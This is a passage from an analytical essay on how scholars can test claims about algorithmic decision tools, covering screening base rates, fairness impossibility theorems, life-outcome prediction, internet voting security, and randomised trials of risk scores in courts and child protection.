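The arithmetic therefore does not rule out every possible tool, and a vendor might promise that the next version will reach that error rate. The scholar should then ask how anyone would check. The agency can measure false alarms well because it has many innocent applicants, but it has few real threats on which to measure detection. If it has records of 20 past threats and the tool catches all 20, that does not prove the tool meets the promised rate, because a tool that misses 14% of threats would catch all 20 about one time in 20. Somebody had also already caught those 20 people, so they may be the easy cases.

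A second check can make a tool like this more useful if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Suppose the flagged applicants go through another check that is also 99% right. About 98 threats and 1,000 innocent people remain, so one flag in 11 is correct. A third independent check leaves about 97 threats and 10 innocent people, which is a good result. Doctors use the same approach when they follow a cheap screening test with a more careful one.

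A second check won't reliably clear innocent people if it shares a weakness with the first. If both search for names that resemble a suspect's, an innocent person with such a name will probably fail both. The second check also has to be affordable, and interviewing 100,000 people for an hour each would keep about 55 officers busy for a year. Finally, it has to be mild. It may be fair to ask an innocent traveller to sit through an hour's interview, but it is not fair to refuse them a visa because the tool flagged them.

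An agency can also avoid this problem by screening fewer people. If ordinary intelligence work narrows the field to 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 are threats, the original tool finds 49 or 50 of them and wrongly flags about 10 others, so about 84% of its flags are correct. The objection is to mass screening for something rare, which is why academics used similar arithmetic in open letters against an EU plan to scan private messages. It doesn't work against a tool that looks for something common, because if half the applicants were threats, 99% of the flags would be correct.

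### Fairness standards that conflict

Reoffending is common enough that rarity is not the problem for courtroom risk scores. They run into a different limit, which mathematicians can prove.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered any method that gives each person a probability of having some trait, such as reoffending. They defined three conditions that people might reasonably expect a fair score to meet:

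- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, 30% of the people who score 0.3 have the trait, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the trait get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the trait get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate. Settling for approximate fairness does not help much, because they also proved that a score that comes close to meeting all three conditions must come close to one of those two cases.

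A little algebra shows why. Let x be the average score of people with the trait and y the average score of people without it. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate p, so

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which gives y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p).

If two groups have different values of p, both can satisfy this only when x = 1 and y = 0. That means everyone with the trait scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

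Most courts and agencies turn a score into a label such as "high risk", and a related result covers labels. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that four quantities are tied together by an identity:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV is the precision ("positive predictive value") and FNR is the share of real cases that the tool misses. The identity holds for any tool because it comes from counting people. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the population. For each correct flag, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the population that is wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the share without the trait, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

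Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in their base rate. In both groups, it has a precision of 0.6 and misses 40% of real cases.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Others flagged wrongly | 200 | 80 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

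A person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get the "high risk" label in one group as in the other, although the label is equally reliable in both. The builders could equalise the false positive rates, but then the precision or the miss rate would have to differ between the groups.

This explains much of the argument about COMPAS. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found recorded reoffending rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Even if precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, that difference would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders, which widened the gap. So ProPublica was right that the errors fell unequally, and the maker, Northpointe, was right that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending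 in both groups.

People draw different policy lessons from this. Northpointe held that equal precision is the proper test of fairness, while ProPublica emphasised who bears the errors. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly made no recommendation on how to handle the conflict. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and proposes examining how the label affects people. In the example above, if a "high risk" label adds 12 months to a sentence, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 3.6 months longer in the group with the higher base rate than in the other group. If the label brings help instead, as the score used by US federal probation officers is meant to, the same gap in error rates means that more people in the group with the higher base rate get help they did not need.

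Other critics conclude that courts should not score defendants at all. Abebe and colleagues report an argument that any feasible pretrial tool will over-predict arrests in stigmatised groups, because those groups have different arrest rates. The theorem gives this view less support than it may seem to, because it applies whether a tool or a person estimates the probabilities. A judge who estimates risk equally well for both groups faces the same conflict, which is harder to see without a score.

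Defenders can also claim too much, as an agency might by saying that nobody should blame its tool because mathematicians have proved disparities inevitable. The theorem does not excuse a disparity of any particular size. With base rates of 50% and 48%, the tool in the table would have false positive rates of 40% and 37%, a gap that few people would protest. The base rates are also open to dispute, because they usually come from arrest records, which partly reflect whom the police watch. A scholar can safely say that this tool cannot be fair in all the ways its defenders suggest, and that somebody has chosen which kind of fairness to give up.

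### How well anyone can predict a life

The fairness theorems would not matter if a tool could predict perfectly. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 is the best-known attempt to find out how close to perfect anyone can get.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, describes how 160 teams built models to predict six outcomes for children at age 15, including school grades, the household's material hardship and whether a parent had lost a job. The data came from a study of children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000, which had surveyed more than 4,200 families repeatedly from birth. The organisers gave the teams nearly 13,000 facts about each family from the child's first nine years, along with the age-15 outcomes for about half the children. The teams had to predict the outcomes for the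 rest.

The score was R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the average for everyone. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. The winning models only slightly beat a simple regression that used four facts chosen by an expert.

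To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, mostly choosing those where the best model had badly misjudged the child's grades. One boy, Charles, was predicted to have grades of 3.15 out of 4 but had 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered. Another child, Bella, had a happy childhood until her father died, which happened after the surveys that the models used.

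Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation among people who look identical in the data. No model can remove it, because the data give no way to tell those people apart. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for such people. More cases or better methods can reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More computing power can't reduce irreducible error either, because it can't supply facts missing from the data, such as those about Charles's basement. Collecting more facts about each person can reduce irreducible error, but it may increase learning error, since there are more patterns to learn from the same number of people.

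That test covered six outcomes from one dataset, and a defender could fairly ask whether the organisers had picked outcomes that were hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by predicting 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The typical gain over a model that used a single fact was 0.01.

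A few things were much easier to predict, including the teenager's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For height, a model using only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine did almost as well as the complex models.

The Netherlands offered better conditions for prediction. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers predicted who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models were trained on government records of about 4 million people, others on a detailed survey of fewer than 1,000. The contest used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted births that were correct with the share of actual births that were predicted. The best model reached 0.59 on the government records and 0.76 on the survey. Births were more common in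 the survey sample, which raises F1, but the survey model still did at least as well after the researchers adjusted for that. Its big advantage was that the survey asked people whether they intended to have children, and predictions based on that answer alone scored 0.64.

A language model fine-tuned on people's life histories scored 0.57, slightly below an older method based on decision trees. Beyond about 100,000 people, extra records made little difference. Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception, and estimated that it would prevent any model from scoring above roughly 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey. The best models scored well below that limit.

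There is evidence that newer methods can do better. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on about 65,000 people from a long-running German survey. It beat classical and deep learning models on every family of tasks, and was three times as good as the best of them at predicting an event together with its timing. Cantrell and colleagues left out methods of this kind, as well as models pretrained on tables of data. A scholar who cites the Fragile Families results as proof that AI cannot predict lives therefore overclaims. But the gains in *LifeSentence* are relative to other models, and the paper's other main result, putting shuffled life events back in order, is not forecasting.

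A model that predicts individuals poorly can still rank them usefully. In the Dutch records, 15% of people had a child, but 55% of those the best model picked out did. A city deciding where to build nurseries could use a model like that. I would be far more worried about a court or a child protection agency using it, because it was wrong about 45% of the people it picked out. Real agencies often predict only weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier than predicting six years ahead. But their models have to work on next year's cases, while the models in the Fragile Families study were tested on children of the same age in the same year. Scholars can reasonably demand that an agency publish its model's accuracy on new cases next to that of a model that uses only one or two obvious facts.

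### Votes and keys

Security is harder than cases like Bella's, where nobody was trying to fool anyone, because attackers look for whatever weakness remains. Security experts are therefore used to asking what every version of a system has in common.

In January 2026, 21 computer scientists published a statement on the CITP Blog, *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*. The signatories included Andrew Appel of Princeton, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and the security writer Bruce Schneier. Their immediate target was VoteSecure, software funded by the entrepreneur Bradley Tusk's Mobile Voting Foundation, but most of the statement concerns internet voting in general.

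The statement identifies three places where an attacker can change votes. Malicious software on a voter's phone can show one choice on the screen and send another. Intruders or insiders can alter votes on the server. Someone who has broken into a county's computers can change electronic ballots before printing, if the county prints them for counting. People commit fraud with paper ballots too, but one person on another continent cannot easily alter many of them at once.

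Researchers have worked for decades on a remedy called end-to-end verifiable voting, which lets voters check that the system recorded and counted their votes correctly. The signatories list several problems with it. Voters check with an app, and an infected app can show them a false result. The check must also not let voters prove to anyone else how they voted, or they could sell their votes. The best known way to prevent this is to have voters check only practice ballots, which the system then throws away, and cast a ballot they have not checked. Most people find this procedure baffling.

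Few voters would bother to check anyway. *Mobile Voting Project's vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps*, an earlier analysis by Appel on CITP Blog, cites evidence that 93% of voters who use touchscreen machines don't look at the printed ballot carefully enough to notice a changed vote. Suppose an attacker changes 1,000 votes in a close race and 7% of the affected voters notice. Seventy people then complain, but none of them can prove it. Election officials can't cancel an election on that basis, because any 70 people could then get one canceled by lying.

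Tusk answered these points in a radio interview, which Appel's post quotes. He said that voters can check a copy of their ballot on a different device and that each jurisdiction can choose how to resolve disputes. He also said that malware is a risk in everything people do online, and that polling places and postal ballots go wrong too. Appel replied that jurisdictions have no working method of resolving disputes to choose from. Banks can trace and reverse a disputed payment, but a secret ballot is designed to be untraceable.

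The developers claim less for VoteSecure than their funder does. In *An open engine for checking ballots*, Kiniry and Zimmerman compare it to a car engine and say a vendor still has to build the car. They say that the checks protect voters only if voters perform them, and that the complete system must do more to plan for infected phones than VoteSecure does. Outside researchers found three problems in the first versions, which the developers say they have fixed. Nobody has used the software in a public election. The developers also point out that Estonia has held binding internet votes since 2005 and Switzerland has run more than 300 federal trials. One signatory, replying to a reader's comment under the statement, said that Estonia relies on national identity cards, which the United States does not have, and that Estonian voters' own devices are still vulnerable.

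A long record without a known disaster is some evidence of safety, but a weak kind when a successful attack might leave no trace.

The case for phone voting is mainly about access. In *Mail-in ballots are still under attack*, Nix (2026), head of the Mobile Voting Project, names soldiers abroad, hospital patients and blind voters who cannot fill in a paper ballot unaided. Nix adds that officials would print each ballot and count it offline. Free Speech For People (2026), an advocacy group, objects that if an attacker has already changed the vote, the printed ballot will show the wrong choice. I think this objection is correct but does not answer the argument about access, which is a serious one.

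In the statement, the signatories claim that no known or foreseeable technology can secure internet voting, and they recommend that nobody use it in public elections. Someone could accept the technical claim and still let blind voters use phones to elect a water board, since few attackers would care about the result. The signatories' expertise gives them much more authority on the technical claim than on this trade-off between access and security.

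Their technical claim has support from an unlikely source, a panel at Berkeley that set out in 2022 to write security standards for internet voting. The panel concluded that responsible standards were not feasible with current technology. Verified Voting (2026) and four other groups cite this conclusion in a letter urging California senators to reject a bill on electronic ballot return. Tusk Philanthropies funded the panel, according to a handout by Verified Voting (2026).

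Four of the 21 signatories, Rivest, Schneier, Steven Bellovin and Michael Specter, had earlier helped write *Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 report by 15 security experts. Law enforcement agencies wanted technology companies to keep a way of decrypting customers' messages and devices when a court ordered it. *Keys Under Doormats* argued that any such arrangement weakens security for everyone. Modern systems often discard their keys after use so that someone who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. A company that has to keep the keys loses this protection. Extra routes into a system also make it more complicated, which leads to more flaws. Whoever stores the keys becomes an attractive target, since one theft could expose millions of people. If one government gets access, others will ask for it too.

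The report challenged governments to specify the system they wanted so that experts could examine it. This is a sensible way to argue against a proposal that has no details, but the report did not prove that safe access is impossible, so officials can still reply that someone more skilled will work out the details.

### Telling the limits apart

A scholar can sort these objections by asking what discovery would make each of them false.

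A limit is proved if a tool could escape it only when one of the proof's assumptions is false. The fairness theorem is such a limit. It holds for every risk score, present or future, unless an agency can show that the groups' base rates are equal or that its predictions are perfect, and perfect prediction is not going to happen. Scholars should state both exceptions every time they cite the theorem, because an opponent who finds them in the paper first will make the theorem look like a trick.

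If an invention would make the objection false, the objection describes a limit of present technology. For internet voting, the invention would have to let ordinary people detect a changed vote on an infected phone and prove the change to an official, without letting them prove to a buyer how they voted. Describing the missing invention is more informative than saying "impossible", and it gives the official something to ask the next vendor. The objection also needs a date, because someone could later invent what is missing.

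If better records would make the objection false, the limit is in the available data. Scholars can test for this with two experiments. In the first, they train the model on more and more people. If accuracy keeps rising, the agency may only need a larger sample. If accuracy levels off and very different methods reach about the same score, as in the Dutch contest, scholars can run the second experiment, which adds new kinds of facts, such as what people say they intend to do. If that fails too, chance may be the cause, but nobody has proved it, because the next useful fact might be one that no survey has asked about.

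Many real objections apply only partly to every version of a tool. When an objection rests on how rare real threats are, the arithmetic is certain, but the error rate is specific to the current tool and the number of real threats is often a guess. A scholar who separates these parts can concede a better error rate without giving up the argument.

Some objections fit none of the three, such as the objection to scoring visa applicants on their future contribution to society. Neither more data nor a better model would have helped, because nobody had decided what counts as contributing.

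## Testing whether the tool does the good claimed for it

Many claims that a tool is beneficial are too vague to test. For example, nobody can tell whether a tool has improved the choice of visa applicants until someone has decided what counts as contributing to society. Before disputing such a claim, a computing scholar has to make it specific enough that evidence could show it to be false, by asking what the tool is supposed to improve, for whom, compared with what existing practice, and who will measure the improvement.

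Cnaf claims that its score helps it pay people exactly what the law entitles them to. One test would be to count the households that are still overpaid or underpaid a year later. The money that inspectors recover is a poorer measure, because it leaves out everyone the agency underpays. The count should also cover disabled claimants separately, since errors could fall overall while inspectors repeatedly visit the same disabled people. The fair comparison is with inspectors who make the same number of visits but choose files some other way, because any set of inspections will find some errors. Since Cnaf has an interest in the result, someone else should ideally do the counting, following a plan published in advance.

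Asking some of these questions early takes less work. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions about whether a prediction task is legitimate at all, for teams to answer when deciding whether to build a tool.

### Accuracy, decisions and lives

Vendors usually offer evidence that their tool was accurate on past cases. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, separates such accuracy from whether the tool predicts better than a judge and whether judges decide better when they have it. A tool can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others.

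The most common measure of accuracy in this research is the AUC, the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend than to a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. An earlier review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, so they rank such a pair correctly about two times in three.

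For that accuracy to do any good, officials must decide differently because of the score, and their new decisions must change what happens to people. The second condition is easy to overlook. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, illustrate it with cash bail, money that a defendant must deposit with the court to go free before trial. They sort defendants into four types:

- "Safe" defendants stay out of trouble with or without cash bail.
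- "Preventable" cases commit a new crime only if the judge releases them without it.
- "Hopeless" cases commit one either way.
- "Backlash" cases commit one only if the judge demands cash.

Cash bail prevents crime only in the preventable group, the defendants who would reoffend if released without bail but not if bail were required. A risk score can't distinguish them from the hopeless group, who would reoffend either way, because it predicts what people do if released without bail. A court could therefore identify every high-risk defendant correctly, demand cash from all of them and prevent no crime.

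### The best case for algorithms

The most impressive evidence for using algorithms in court comes from a simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who had helped prove the fairness theorem, wrote the paper with Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jure Leskovec and Jens Ludwig. They used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the algorithm predicted missed court dates. It built many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

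Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. The researchers got around this by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although they see similar defendants. Suppose that lenient judges release 90 people in 100 and stricter judges release 80, of whom 14 miss court. The algorithm takes the 90 people whom the lenient judges released and jails the 10 it considers riskiest. The other 80 were actually released, so the researchers know how many of them missed court and don't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done. If only 11 missed court, the algorithm chose better than the stricter judges.

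This method can only make lenient judges stricter. To simulate replacing the judges' decisions entirely, the team had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, using released defendants with similar records. They also checked how the results changed if the jailed defendants were more dangerous than their records suggested. In the main simulation, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. It could do this while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

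These large gains came mostly from correcting a recognisable mistake. Judges were releasing many people whom the algorithm ranked as very risky and jailing others whom it ranked as safe. In a later paper, Mullainathan and a co-author describe a justice system in which similar defendants get different treatment from different judges, and from the same judge on different days. A critic who compares an algorithm with a wise and consistent judge is using a standard of judging that most defendants never get.

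Mullainathan also argued in a 2019 New York Times article, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, that bias is easier to find in an algorithm than in a person. Years earlier, he and Marianne Bertrand had sent employers thousands of invented résumés and found that those with typically white names got about 50% more calls than those with typically black names. That study took months of fieldwork and offered no way to retrain the managers responsible. In 2019 he and other colleagues studied an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the algorithm predicted what patients would cost and the health system spent less on black patients. The researchers could find this in the data, and changing what the algorithm predicted greatly reduced the bias.

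The argument is good for algorithms that outsiders can examine. But the hospital researchers had records that most critics never get, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the maker of COMPAS publishes little about how the tool works. A flaw in a widely used algorithm also affects everyone the algorithm scores until the owner agrees to fix it, while a prejudiced manager affects one office.

The bail simulation has a different weakness, which is that it assumes judges would do what the algorithm recommended.

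### What judges did with the scores

Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using more than a million criminal cases. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016 as judges returned to their old habits. Stevenson found that the number of people who got out of jail rose only slightly, and that missed court dates and new crimes also rose.

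Judges in Kentucky could overrule the score, as could judges at sentencing in Virginia. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared the two states and concluded that a tool's effects depend crucially on how judges use it. Virginia's judges were often lenient with young offenders despite their high scores. Youth predicts reoffending, but many people think it also makes an offender less blameworthy. The judges may therefore have understood the score but disagreed with what it implied.

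Researchers who make a before-and-after comparison like Kentucky's can mistake some other change for the effect of the tool. A randomised trial avoids this by choosing at random which cases get a score. Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and their collaborators have run several such trials of the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of US jurisdictions use. It scores defendants from 1 to 6, separately for the risk of missing court and of a new crime, and flags a raised risk of violence. It uses only their age and eight facts about their criminal history. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation.

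In Dane County, Wisconsin, the trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and court officials saw the score in a random half of hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1,891 cases and found that showing officials the score did not make their bail decisions more accurate. Decisions based on the score alone would generally have been worse, mainly because more people who would have behaved well without cash bail would have been required to pay it.

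The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found that officials responded to the score. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, they released 45% without cash bail when they could see the score and 58% when they could not. But new criminal activity was almost the same, at 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

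Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations: the score did not distinguish risk well in Dane County, and bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. Even among people scoring 5, the score changed only about 13 decisions in 100. If those 13 people were typical, bail would roughly be expected to change the behaviour of fewer than one of them. A more accurate score could help only by identifying the 5% of defendants whose behaviour bail changes, which the score was not designed to do.

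Imai and colleagues published the latest results in June 2026, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges released 23.6% of defendants without cash bail when they had the score and 18.3% when they did not. Combining the paper's rearrest rates for different groups of cases gives overall two-year rates of about 17% with the score and 16% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

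Whether the Public Safety Assessment reduces the use of bail therefore depends on where it is used. In Dane County, officials were already releasing about three-quarters of defendants without cash bail, and the assessment's score changed which defendants they released this way more than how many. In Utah, judges were much harsher than the score recommended, so seeing it made them more lenient.

Whether Utah's result is an improvement depends on values. Imai and colleagues calculated the overall benefit many times, varying how much harm they attributed to cash bail, to crimes by people on bail and to unnecessary detention. The more harm someone attributes to cash bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the score.

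Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. Defenders can fairly reply that nobody has tested how the algorithm from the New York simulation affects such decisions. Most courts use simple formulas, and the review found only one advanced machine learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. But defenders who make this reply also concede that the simulated gains are not evidence for the tools courts have bought.

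### Where a tool helped

A tool used in child protection has produced better results. In one large Colorado county, teams of social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They have only minutes for each report and investigate about 30%. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in which the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen group of families. The score estimated the chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years, based mostly on the family's past contact with the agency.

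The trial included 4,681 children and ran for 17 months from November 2020. Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records for the 3,431 children reported in the first year. Children in the control group averaged 0.21 hospital visits for injuries. Access to the score reduced this by 0.06, or 29%, though given the statistical uncertainty, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The share of children in the worst 1% for hospital-recorded harm also fell sharply.

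The teams seem to have made better use of other information. Their meeting notes show that with the score available, they paid more attention to every child in a report, to who had custody and to what was new in the allegation. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams some of the effort of piecing together the family's history. The teams didn't investigate more families or more of the children with high scores. Black children with low scores had been more likely to be investigated than other children with low scores, and the tool removed most of that difference without a measurable increase in harm.

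The results call for caution, partly because the researchers had not planned to restrict the hospital analysis to the first year, though they disclose this and got similar results with the full sample. A research programme led partly by the tool's developer also supported the trial. Parents could have avoided hospitals for fear of another report, but total visits did not fall significantly, and neither did visits for cancer or COVID. The use of hospital records is a strength because neither the social workers nor the developer controlled them.

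A second trial also found benefits. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised whether supervisors in Northampton County saw a risk score, across 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. When supervisors saw the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

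This benefit came with a much larger intrusion into family life than the benefit in Colorado did. Later reports are also a weaker measure than injuries, because a child in foster care has less contact with the parents whom people might report. Still, two randomised trials in different counties found that children did better when staff had a score.

### Putting the burden of proof on developers

These trials are a good test of the most systematic critique of such tools, *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). *Against Predictive Optimization* examines systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and then make decisions about them on that basis. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents, chose eight applications and found the same seven flaws in all of them. They conclude that any such system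 is illegitimate by default unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws, and they provide 27 questions for people who want to challenge one.

The table sets their seven flaws beside the trials in Dane County and Colorado.

| Flaw | Pretrial score, Dane County | Child-protection score, Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions need not lead to good decisions | Bail changed the behaviour of about 5% of defendants | Investigations reached children at greater risk, though teams did not simply follow the score |
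| The target differs from the real concern | New arrests stand in for new crimes | Removal from home stands in for harm |
| The training data differ from the cases at hand | Every jurisdiction uses the same formula | Developers used data from 2010–2014 for decisions in 2020–2022 |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Missed court dates rose only modestly with the score | The AUC was 0.76, and higher scores went with more hospital-recorded harm |
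| Some groups fare worse | Racial disparities did not change | Racial disparities in harm and investigations narrowed |
| People cannot contest the result | Defence lawyers could see the score | Families often never learn that anyone reported them |
| People can game the system | Hard to do with age and a criminal record | Hard to do with past agency records |

The list explains what happened in Dane County well. Its first and fourth flaws are almost the same as the two explanations that Griffin and colleagues reached independently. The list explains the Colorado results less well. The tool there had an imperfect target, old data and little scope for families to object, yet children still suffered fewer injuries.

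Wang and colleagues criticize systems that make decisions, but one of their own examples, COMPAS, only advises people, so they would have trouble excluding the Colorado tool on the ground that it did the same. They could better answer that their seven flaws are reasons to expect failure, and that a tool can have several of them and still do better than the existing practice. Social workers without a score also predict harm from incomplete information, and families cannot easily contest those predictions either.

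Wang and colleagues are right that the developer should carry the burden of evidence, since the developer has the data and makes the claim. But a developer can explain how a design avoids seven flaws without showing that it helps anyone. This suggests also asking for a randomised trial that measures an outcome that matters to the people affected. Such a trial is much better evidence of benefit, and the Colorado trial shows that an agency can run one while introducing a tool. A trial would not settle every question on Wang and colleagues' list, because a tool that reduces injuries may still give families no way to challenge their scores.

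### Checking a savings claim

Governments now describe the benefits of AI mostly as savings in time and money. In June 2025, the UK's Government Digital Service reported that 20,000 civil servants who tried Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Ministers presented this as almost two weeks a year for each person.

The figure came from a survey of users, so it measures how much time staff believed they had saved compared with their memory of working without the assistant. No control group did the same work without it. It is also unclear who benefits. Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a working day, which becomes a saving for taxpayers only if a department employs fewer people or gets more done. Otherwise it may be a worthwhile benefit to staff, but it does not reduce the budget.

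The Department for Business and Trade, which took part, published its own evaluation in August 2025, based on 1,000 licences. Most users were satisfied and reported saving time on tasks such as writing and summarising. But the evaluators found no robust evidence that the department had become more productive, and in a small observed exercise, people using Copilot analysed data more slowly and less accurately than people without it. Both studies tested software from late 2024, and AI systems have improved enormously since then. Neither result is therefore a good guide to how much time an assistant would save today, whether a minister cites the first or a critic cites the second.

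Claims about savings can also withstand this kind of questioning. Grimon and Mills estimate that the Colorado tool cost about $280,000 over two years and prevented about 20 cases of serious maltreatment. Using a low published estimate of $250,000 in lifetime costs per case, a quarter of it paid by government, they calculate public savings of $1.25 million. Five prevented cases would cover the tool's cost, and the plausible number, allowing for statistical uncertainty, is roughly 7 to 33. The calculation is weakest where it assumes that every child kept out of the worst 1% for hospital-recorded harm was a prevented case of maltreatment. The savings would also arrive over decades, in the budgets of schools, courts and health insurers, so the county that paid for the tool might see very little of them.

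Agencies can test efficiency claims with trials too. Peru's environmental enforcement agency randomly assigned analysts to receive their cases from either a manager or an algorithm. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) found in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* that the algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, while giving analysts a suggested completion date raised that share by about 4 points. Asking staff whether the new system felt efficient might not have revealed this.

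Critics have to accept trial results that go against them. A scholar who tells a county board that risk scores have never protected a child is wrong, and the vendor's representative will probably have the Colorado paper ready to cite. The board then has little reason to believe the scholar's other objections, including the sound ones. The scholar would do far better to raise the Colorado result first and ask whether the county's plan resembles what the trial tested. Colorado's social workers helped design their tool, trained with it and remained free to ignore it. A county that wants to require an investigation above a certain score cannot rely on that evidence, because Grimon and Mills examined such a rule and concluded that it was unlikely to help.

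## Comparing the tool with remedies that need no technology

The Colorado trial did not compare the risk score with other ways the county could have spent $280,000, such as hiring more social workers or giving the families practical help. Researchers rarely make that comparison. A tool can therefore pass a good trial and still be a worse use of the money than a remedy that needs no technology.

### How a tool displaces other remedies

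In a 2019 paper on fairness in machine learning, Andrew Selbst and four co-authors described the "solutionism trap", the failure to recognise that the best answer to a problem may not involve technology. The trap is easy to fall into because teams usually start with a model. They ask how to make it accurate, then fair, then explainable, and may never ask whether to have a model at all.

Abebe and colleagues gave the example of equalising college offers instead of improving schools. Suppose a university's model makes offers to 30% of applicants from rich neighbourhoods and 15% of applicants from poor ones. Its data scientists can adjust the model until the two rates match. Some applicants benefit this year, but teaching in the poor neighbourhoods doesn't improve. Improving it would take longer and cost far more.

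The adjustment could hinder better teaching by using up money and the attention of people who care about inequality. It could also narrow the problem to what the university can compute. The university has data on applicants, so its measure of fairness leaves out a pupil who left school at 16. Abebe and colleagues see a similar danger in hiring, where an employer that perfects its choice of recruits may overlook a hostile workplace that drives them out. The adjustment also lets the university's leaders appear to have acted, because they can report that the gap in offers is zero. Anyone who wants a more expensive remedy then has to explain why that isn't enough.

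A defender could fairly reply that universities do not run schools, and that no school would gain a teacher if the university left its offers unequal. The displacement argument works best when one decision-maker could fund either remedy, as a state government could here. A scholar who makes the argument should name that decision-maker and the rival remedy, because an official cannot budget for a general call to "address the root causes."

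### More places or a better model

When a programme hands out help, the obvious alternative to improving its model is to provide more help. Suppose a city has 100 places on a scheme for people at risk of losing their homes. It fills them using a model with a precision of 40%, so 40 places go to people who need them.

The city could pay for a model with a precision of 50%, which would reach 10 more people in need. Or it could pay for 50 more places. Those would go to people further down the list, where the model is right less often. If its precision there is 30%, the extra places reach 15 more people in need. The places are the better buy when each additional person costs less to reach that way:

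cost of places / 15 < cost of better model / 10

so the places win if they cost less than 1.5 times as much as the model improvement. If the improvement costs €60,000, the city should prefer the places at any price below €90,000, or €1,800 each.

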